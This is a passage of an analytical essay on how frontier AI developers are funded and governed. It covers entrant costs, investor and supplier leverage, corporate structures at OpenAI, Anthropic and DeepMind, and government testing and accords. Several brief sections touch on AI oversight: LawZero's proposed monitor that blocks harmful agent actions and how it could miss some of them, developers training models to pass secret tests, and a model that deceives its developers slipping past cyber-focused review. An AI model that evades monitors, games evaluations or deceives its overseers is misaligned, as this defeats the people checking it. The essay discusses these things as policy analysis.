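| Cost | Assumption | If Anthropic's spending stays level | If Anthropic's spending keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
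| Research computing | 70% of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026 | $28 billion | $60 billion |
| Research staff | 2,000 people at $1.5 million each, including shares | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Data, security, software and offices | A round figure | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | | $32 billion | $64 billion |

The growing case assumes that spending quadruples over the year, as it has in recent years. If spending grows smoothly, it averages 3 ÷ ln 4, or about 2.16, times the starting rate. This may be somewhat too high. Anthropic's contracts commit it to $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, and 70% of that is $49 billion, which would lower the total to $53 billion.

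An entrant content to stay six months behind could spend much less, because it could copy published methods and skip experiments that had failed elsewhere. But an entrant that wanted to match the leader would probably have to commit far more than one year's money. Anthropic's computing deals last from one to 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and the company has blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

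The entrant's greatest disadvantage is its lack of customers. Anthropic's customers pay for nearly all of its research, so staying at the frontier currently costs its investors little. The entrant would have to raise all the money for its research. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing, but that conclusion comes from a study of Anthropic and is less reassuring for a company with no revenue.

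### Comparison with public budgets

The next table compares the entrant's budget with some large public projects. The figures in today's money are approximate. The last column shows how long Anthropic would take to spend the same sum on computing at its third-quarter rate.

| Project | Cost in today's money | Period | Time for Anthropic to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI security package, October 2026 | $0.8 billion | Unspecified | 1 week |
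| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | $1.5 billion | One year | 2 weeks |
| Manhattan Project | $35 billion | About four years | 11 months |
| New entrant's budget | $32–64 billion | One year | 10–20 months |
| Apollo programme | $320 billion | Thirteen years | 8 years |

Matching Anthropic for a year would therefore cost about as much as the whole Manhattan Project, and perhaps nearly twice as much. It would also cost more than an average year of Apollo. But the American economy has grown so much since the 1960s that $64 billion would be about 0.2% of national output today, compared with about 0.25% for Apollo in an average year. The United States could clearly afford this. For Britain it would be about 1.6% of national output, well over half of what the country spends on defence.

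Britain's announced spending is much smaller. Its package of more than £600 million for AI security includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will be an independent non-profit. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

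The government also announced up to £200 million for the lab from OpenAI and Anthropic, but *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that none of this is cash. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits cost a company less than their face value. If serving the lab costs Anthropic the same per pound of usage as serving its other customers, £100 million of credits would cost it less than £20 million.

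Depending on the companies is not a serious conflict of interest for this lab, because its job is to defend against diseases, not to judge its suppliers. It would be a bigger problem for an organisation that tests their models. Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing to British AI safety research, more than the government's new funding for the AI Security Institute. Nvidia sells chips to almost every frontier developer, and its chief executive opposed the slowdown Amodei proposed.

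### Whether only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier

Some critics think these costs make a developer's good intentions almost irrelevant. They argue that only large technology companies and very large investors can supply the money, and that these backers will not risk it on a developer that might refuse to release a profitable model. If a developer does put safety ahead of profit, its suppliers can offer their chips to a rival, and its researchers will move there too. Only developers that maximise profit will then remain at the frontier, whatever their founders wanted. They will pay for safety work that makes products more reliable, but they will avoid or weaken any safeguard that costs more than it earns.

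The critics most often cite the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back in charge within five days.

#### Leverage

Anthropic's filing supports the claim about suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned they could put their own computing needs first, and could learn things about its business that would help them compete. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their online marketplaces.

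Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on a few companies for its computing. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it will equip data centres that other companies run for it. This gives Anthropic more control over its computing, but it still depends on the same few companies, because Google, its chip partner Broadcom, and Amazon are among those helping to finance the infrastructure.

Investors seem to have less leverage than the critics expect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The founders also kept control of most votes. Investors still paid more than the expected price range. They may believe that a company growing this fast will make them rich regardless of its charter, and they could become less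 patient if growth stopped. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, which suggests that the company was worried about investors' reactions.

#### Revenue as a condition of survival

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its computing for years, while its customers can leave at any time. Tully reports that 70% of the value of Anthropic's main infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that Anthropic must grow its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend.

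Anthropic would need less revenue to survive than to recoup the money. If its revenue stayed at $80 billion a year until the end of 2030, it would receive $340 billion over those four and a quarter years. It would owe about $448 billion under its existing commitments, and other cash costs at their present rate would add $77 billion, leaving a shortfall of about $185 billion. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale raised $81 billion, although some of that may have gone to existing shareholders. So it could just about survive four years without growth, ignoring tax, interest and new commitments. If revenue fell by half, its cash would run out in 2029.

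Anthropic can therefore afford to stop growing for a while, but not to lose most of its customers. According to Sacra, many companies use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move their work to whichever is better. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes part of this slowdown to a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were improving.

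The survival argument is therefore stronger against slowing down alone than against an agreement to slow down. If every leading model improved more slowly, customers would have no better model to switch to, and Anthropic's current revenue would cover most of its costs.

#### Costly choices

Several developers appear to have made choices that cost them money, which they would not do if they only maximised profit. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from ordinary customers and has postponed training its next model. It lost a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million because it would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. A company that cared only about revenue would have a strong reason not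 to look for such customers.

A critic can reply that each of these choices was good for business in the long run. Restraint reassures governments and large customers, and it helps with recruitment. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its filing that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt it was not living up to its values. Anthropic's promise to keep advertisements out of Claude is easy to explain this way, since the company advertised the promise at the Super Bowl.

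But if every sacrifice counts as an investment in reputation, no evidence could refute the argument. A fairer test is how much a developer will give up. None of Anthropic's choices cost it more than a modest share of its revenue, and none made it lose its place at the frontier. That fits a company that accepts somewhat lower profits for the sake of safety as long as it can keep up, which counts against the claim that a safety-focused developer behaves exactly like any other. But it gives little reason to expect a sacrifice that would put the company's position at risk.

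The pressure on frontier developers is mainly to keep up with rivals, so the word "profit" is also slightly misleading. A company that wanted the most profit next year would cut the research that takes up most of its computing. Frontier developers keep funding that research because they fear falling behind, and investors encourage them because they expect the winners to earn far more later. This pressure may be worse for safety than ordinary pressure for profit, because a developer cannot satisfy it by earning a comfortable return.

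Safety work competes with research on more capable models for computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, so outsiders may soon be able to see which gets more. If the share for safety fell whenever a rival released a better model, that would be good evidence for the critics.

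### What smaller sums can buy

Anthropic's first investors put in $124 million in 2021. That was enough to start a company that later reached the frontier, but today it would pay for 28 hours of Anthropic's computing. Two newer organisations are trying to make advanced AI safe while spending far less than the leaders.

#### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had voted to dismiss Altman, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as its first and only product. Having no other products would free it from short-term commercial pressure. It raised $1 billion within three months and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

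This is a counterexample to the idea that investors only support developers with products and revenue. The company's investors presumably expect a vast profit eventually, but they agreed to wait. By the end of 2025 it had released no model and published no major result. Meta had tried to buy the company and then hired Gross away, which shows that a company can avoid pressure from impatient investors and still lose people to richer rivals.

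In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that Safe Superintelligence's research budget was closer to its rivals' than it looked, because they spent so much on products and on serving customers. Anthropic's accounts undermine this. Its research computing, excluding the cost of serving customers, came to about $7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice everything Safe Superintelligence had raised by the end of 2025. Sutskever's stronger argument was that progress now depends on new ideas, which researchers can test on a fairly small scale. He also said the company might release something earlier after all, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

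A secretive company can hardly influence anyone until it succeeds. If it did discover a safer and better way to build AI, it could keep the method to itself and raise tens of billions of dollars to use it at full scale, which would bring back the pressures it was founded to avoid. It could instead publish the method, but richer developers would probably use it to build more capable models as well as safer ones.

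#### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic now spends $30 million on computing in about seven hours.

LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would propose theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Each answer would be a probability, so the system could indicate uncertainty where a chatbot might be confidently wrong.

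One use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for another developer's AI agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the probability exceeds a set limit. The limit would have to be very low. If agents took 10 million actions a day and the limit were one in a million, the guardrail could in the worst case let through ten harmful actions a day. It would also need to estimate the risk of rare events accurately from little data, and detect harmful plans whose separate steps look harmless.

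LawZero does not need to match the frontier developers to influence them, because those developers could add its guardrail to their own agents. The running cost would not be a great obstacle. If checking every action took as much computing as the agent itself, Anthropic's cost of serving customers would double, to at most about 36 cents per dollar of revenue. Customers might object, though, to slower agents and mistaken refusals.

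The guardrail would be hard to build. Bengio believes that it must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, and $30 million is not enough to train a frontier model from scratch. LawZero could adapt an open-weight model, but the best of these trail the leading agents by months. The 2025 paper only lays out a research plan, and no frontier developer appears to have adopted the design. LawZero could more realistically succeed by showing on smaller models that the method catches harmful actions that existing monitors miss. A frontier developer that wanted the same protection could then pay for the large version.

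## Corporate structures meant to keep a developer to its purpose

LawZero is funded by donations, so it has no shareholders to satisfy. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars has to turn to investors, who normally get the right to replace a board that gives up too much profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each looked for a legal structure that would raise the money without giving investors that right.

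### Five devices

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and fire the chief executive, and shareholders can sue directors who neglect their interests. Developers have used five devices to change this arrangement, often several at once.

A nonprofit has no owners, but its board can control a company that does. A capped-profit company limits how much each investor can earn and passes anything above the limit to a nonprofit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property, such as shares, to serve an aim instead of particular people. Special voting shares give their holders more voting power than their financial stake alone would.

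| Device | Who appoints and removes directors | Who may sue | When purpose and profit conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board, which also picks its own successors | Mainly the state attorney general | Purpose comes first |
| Capped profit | No change | Investors, over their contracts | Profit counts up to the cap |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless the charter says otherwise | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors balance the two |
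| Purpose trust | Trustees, for the seats attached to their shares | Whoever the trust agreement names | Trustees follow the purpose, but the directors they elect still balance |
| Special voting shares | Whoever holds the shares | Other shareholders, for abuse of control | The holder decides |

Being a public benefit corporation constrains a developer less than the name suggests. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, directors of such a company owe no duty to the people its purpose is meant to help. Shareholders in a listed company can sue over how directors balance profit against purpose if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. But courts accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A board therefore runs little risk of breaching this duty whether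 it withholds a dangerous model or releases it, and its decision depends largely on who chose the directors.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Elon Musk and other donors pledged $1 billion, but only a fraction arrived, and the cost of computing soon outgrew what donors would pay. In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. The earliest investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything more would go to the nonprofit.

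A very high cap on investors' returns does little to restrain a young company, because an investor still far below the cap wants growth as much as any other investor. The cap starts to matter only after an enormous success, when investors have the most to gain from removing it. Investors in OpenAI's 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to cut a planned investment by billions of dollars unless OpenAI restructured by the end of that year.

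#### Why the board could not use its power

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members, who answered to no shareholder. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat. On 17 November four of the six voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They clearly had the legal power to do this. Altman returned five days later, and three of the four then left the board.

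OpenAI's board controlled the company but not most of what made it valuable. Fortune (2026) puts OpenAI's staff at 770, and nearly all of them threatened to join Microsoft. The threat was credible because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could have continued the work with them. If the board had held out, it might have kept OpenAI's name and charter while frontier development moved to Microsoft, which it did not control, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in.

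Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board weakened its position by giving no specific reasons, so staff could not tell what danger was supposed to justify the loss. The board might have lasted longer if it had documented a safety case for the dismissal and chosen a successor whom the staff trusted.

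The episode is imperfect evidence about disputes over safety. Fortune reports that safety concerns were part of the board's motive, but a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in 2024 that the board acted because of a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. The board was also asking employees to give up a popular chief executive, and those who refused might still accept a delayed product.

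Fortune compares OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. At both companies, the board had authority over the mission but did not own the business. Ben & Jerry's independent board kept that authority after Unilever bought the company. When Ben & Jerry's said in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states responded by selling pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever later sold the Israeli business over the board's objections.

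#### The 2025 recapitalisation

The failed dismissal started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object, because they can go to court to protect a charity's assets. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

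On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Fortune (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the plan in court after securing concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

- The nonprofit appoints and removes the corporation's directors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
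- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. This rule appears in a signed memorandum from the California Attorney General (2025).
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* explains.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the corporation's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
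- The nonprofit must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights. Obsolete reports that both officials reserved the right to go to court in a dispute.

The mission-only rule is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance. If an investor sued because a safety delay had lost money, the directors could answer that the charter forbade them to consider the loss. But the rule leaves them to decide what counts as a safety issue and what the mission requires. A director who believes that humanity benefits when OpenAI stays ahead could vote to release a risky model on the grounds that the release serves the mission.

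The rule on separate directors is also weak, because all but two of the nonprofit's directors may sit on both boards, so the nonprofit could largely be supervising itself. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal looks like an attempt to do so, but it failed, which supports his conclusion.

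#### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now runs a rival developer. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had accepted his donations for a charity and turned it into a business. Enforcing a charity's purpose is the attorney general's job, and donors usually can't sue to do it, so the case also raised the question of who else can.

In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion while Musk's lawsuit continued, and OpenAI completed it seven months later. Altman and Greg Brockman, whom Musk accused in the suit, were still running OpenAI at the end of November 2026. The attorneys general obtained written conditions without suing, although Musk's case may have added to the pressure on OpenAI to accept them.

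### Anthropic

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation, with no nonprofit parent, since its founding in 2021. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust that would gradually gain the right to elect most of the board. Many of the trust's terms remained undisclosed for three years, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described it as opaque days before Anthropic filed to go public. The filing of 26 October 2026 disclosed the trust agreement and a new share structure.

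The cover of Anthropic's filing describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
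| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

#### The trust

Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four directors and the general shareholder vote elects three. One of the trust's four choices needs additional approval, so the trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

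Zinner reports that the trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. That committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. The trustees have no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) noted when announcing the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

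The other three trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If so, the trustees may be good at spotting a badly run company but depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

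*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It acts mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes an important exception. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve it. A company under competitive pressure would be very likely to use that argument, so this veto could matter more than the trust's general powers.

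#### The founders' vote

Anthropic's Class F share gives the founders a majority in general shareholder votes, including elections for the three directors the trust does not choose. Issuing more shares cannot dilute this majority. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing any of this control. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

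Even then, outsiders could not take over quickly. KSL reports that the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of directors would face election each year. The trust would still elect the majority.

#### Changing the trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it disclosed that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes. The company's charter gave shareholders no such power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, October 2026) found that converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, so any way of overriding the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was then still secret.

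Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic has in effect given its leaders and staff a formal right to do what Altman did with his staff's support at OpenAI in 2023, when he prevailed over the board.

There is a reasonable case for some such right. The trustees choose one another, so a trust that nobody could overrule would be accountable to no one. Trustees could also misjudge a technical question that the founders and staff understand better. But the people who can overrule the trust are those whose work it is supposed to check, and most of them own shares that might lose value from a delay. A court or a public regulator would have less of a conflict of interest.

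#### What public shareholders can do

In its filing, Anthropic warns Class A shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Their votes matter in the rare case that the founders deadlock. Their other options are to sell their shares or sue.

Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, have held them for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, and Anthropic's charitable fund has about 5%. None of these shares carry votes, so voting shares make up at most about two-thirds of the company. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing, which means a tenth of the voting shares would cost up to $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement. An ordinary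 shareholder who thinks the founders have ignored the trust mostly depends on the trustees to sue.

### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders tried to get protections for the company's purpose from Google, which already owned it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to create an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google never disclosed who sat on the board or what it decided.

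Over the following years DeepMind's leaders negotiated for more independence from Google. One plan would have turned DeepMind into a "global interest company" with independent directors and a duty to the public, while Google continued to fund it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without success. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. In 2025 the company dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

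DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with when they asked its owner to keep funding the company while giving up control of it. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, Google forgave £1.1 billion of its debts that year, and nearly all its revenue came from other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The founders could have threatened to leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, but Google would have kept the technology and the computers.

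An owner can easily remove oversight that has no legal standing, as happened with DeepMind's health business. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of outside experts to review its work with British hospitals. When Google took over the health team two years later, the panel closed.

The founders' bargaining power was probably greatest just before the sale. Anthropic created its trust before Amazon and Google made most of their investments, and both accepted non-voting shares. Investors who want a stake in a fast-growing company will accept restrictions that an existing owner would refuse.

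### A six-month delay

Suppose each developer's board wants to hold back a profitable model for six months because tests suggest it is dangerous, but staff, investors and cloud suppliers all object. Google DeepMind has no such independent board, so in its case the unit's leaders want the delay.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order the delay | The corporation's board or the nonprofit's safety committee | The board | Alphabet's management |
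| Can outside investors elect a new board? | No, the nonprofit appoints it | No, the trust and the founders elect it | Not against Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have about half of Alphabet's votes |
| Who could formally undo the delay | The nonprofit, by replacing directors | The trust, by replacing its directors, or the founders and employees, by overruling the trust | Alphabet's management or board |
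| Main informal threat | Staff leave for a rival | Staff leave for a rival | Staff leave for a rival |

#### At OpenAI

OpenAI's investors would have the weakest legal case of the three, because its directors must ignore financial interests when they decide on safety. Staff would be a greater danger than investors, because they could still threaten to move together to Microsoft, which has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. That threat worked in 2023, but Microsoft might be less eager to hire them now that it also buys models from Anthropic.

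The directors know what happened to their predecessors, and that may matter more than any clause. A board that expects to lose a confrontation will tend to avoid one, for example by accepting a three-week delay instead of a six-month one. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 in September 2026, its management supported the decision, so nobody had to use the safety committee's power to force a halt. A successor was on sale by November.

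#### At Anthropic

Whether Anthropic can sustain a delay for safety depends almost entirely on its founders. If they support the delay, investors cannot replace the board, and a lawsuit would probably fail because the directors may weigh safety against profit. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was an easy case because its chief executive announced it himself.

Suppose the founders oppose the delay. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three, and the board could dismiss Dario Amodei if he refused to comply. But one defector among the four would be enough for the model to be released. An empty seat could have the same effect. loops found that the trust had left one of its seats vacant since May 2026, which left three directors on each side, and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. For more than four months, the trust therefore had no majority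 if the chief executive disagreed with it.

If the four directors held firm, the founders could turn to the employees, who in this example also object to the delay. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. This would take longer than resigning, and a six-month delay could be over before they finished. The founders might also not get the support they needed, because some employees joined Anthropic for its safety mission.

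Anthropic could afford to wait. Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales. Even if every customer left, that money and the cash it already had would cover six months of its commitments (roughly $35 billion) seven times over, not counting its other costs.

Suppliers would have some leverage through their contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic could miss if a model were delayed. But Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November, which counted towards its promised funding, and Zinner reports that only $10 billion remained available afterwards. Losing the remainder would be unpleasant for Anthropic but not dangerous. Zinner also notes that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier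 has used them to apply pressure.

#### At Google DeepMind

Google can best afford a delay because it earns most of its money from other products. It also makes its own chips and owns its data centres, so no cloud supplier could threaten it. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could protect a decision to delay from other shareholders.

Nothing in Google's structure gives anyone a duty to insist on delaying a model. If Demis Hassabis wanted to hold a model back and Alphabet's chief executive wanted to sell it, Hassabis could try persuasion, threaten to resign, or give in. If DeepMind's negotiations with Google had succeeded, it would have had independent directors to appeal to. Google could therefore easily delay a model if Alphabet's leaders wanted to, but a delay would be almost impossible without their support.

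### Which features have held

Special voting shares have the longest record of withstanding pressure. Mark Zuckerberg kept spending tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite complaints from Meta's investors, because they could not outvote him. But such shares protect whatever the founders want, so at Anthropic they will protect safety only as long as at least four of the seven founders put it first.

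The attorneys general's power over charities has also held. OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control and had billions of dollars depending on a restructuring, but it still had to leave the nonprofit in charge. The officials did not depend on OpenAI for money or computing, and OpenAI's employees could not take away their power by resigning. However, OpenAI needed the attorneys general to agree to a single transaction. They would find it harder to intervene in the release of a model, which may take days and depend on technical evidence that they have no staff to assess.

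Three other features failed. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, but reinstated him five days later under pressure from his staff and Microsoft. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits once the cap threatened to cost them a great deal of money. Google's promise of an ethics board had no effect that outsiders could see.

The newest features have not yet faced a real conflict. OpenAI's safety committee has not publicly stopped a release against management's wishes, and no court has ruled on the requirement that the company's directors consider only the mission. Anthropic's trust has elected directors but has not publicly opposed the founders. These powers may still have some influence, because managers may drop a plan they expect a committee or trust to reject, and outsiders would never hear about it.

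Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust, where a disagreement between the two could become visible. Open criticism there would be a modest sign of independence. It would be much stronger evidence if the trustees refused to approve a release that Anthropic defended by pointing to its rivals' models, and the founders and employees let the refusal stand.

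## What governments can make private developers do

Other parts of government also have powers over developers, some weaker and some much stronger than those the attorneys general used to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in charge. The table lists six of these powers, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Legal basis | Use or attempted use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | None needed | White House accord, September 2026 | Leading companies signed, with no penalty for breaking it |
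| Buying | Contract and procurement law | The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude | Anthropic refused and the Pentagon excluded it |
| Testing | The developer's consent in the US and Britain; the AI Act in the EU | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers have submitted several models voluntarily |
| Requiring disclosure | State laws, consumer-protection law, the AI Act | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas, 2026 | The investigation continues |
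| Blocking release | Export controls, the AI Act | Commerce Department order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Customers lost both models for more than two weeks |
| Taking control | Perhaps the Defense Production Act | The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic, February 2026 | The Pentagon did not carry it out |

The ranking is approximate. A government can do a company great damage as a customer if it also frightens off the company's other customers, even though buying looks like a weak power.

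### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a procedure for testing models before release, but only for their cyber capabilities. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

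A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The developer can refuse all of this, because the order expressly avoids creating a mandatory licence.

A developer that waits 30 days for the government while its rivals don't could lose its lead, though it can use that time for its own tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift in federal policy from safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against outside threats. The order would not cover a model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking.

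The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It recommends giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reviewed a draft in Washington, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Officials have a good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. Secrecy about the procedure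 is harder to justify, since outsiders can't tell whether a company followed it or whether officials treated its rivals the same way.

The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model later that month. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which may have made a voluntary review more attractive to both companies. But they already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department, so they might have cooperated anyway.

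### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump announced an agreement with the industry. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI.

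The accord has four voluntary steps. Each company will set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The fourth step is probably internal auditing, since the committee will also hear from internal auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalty, and the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

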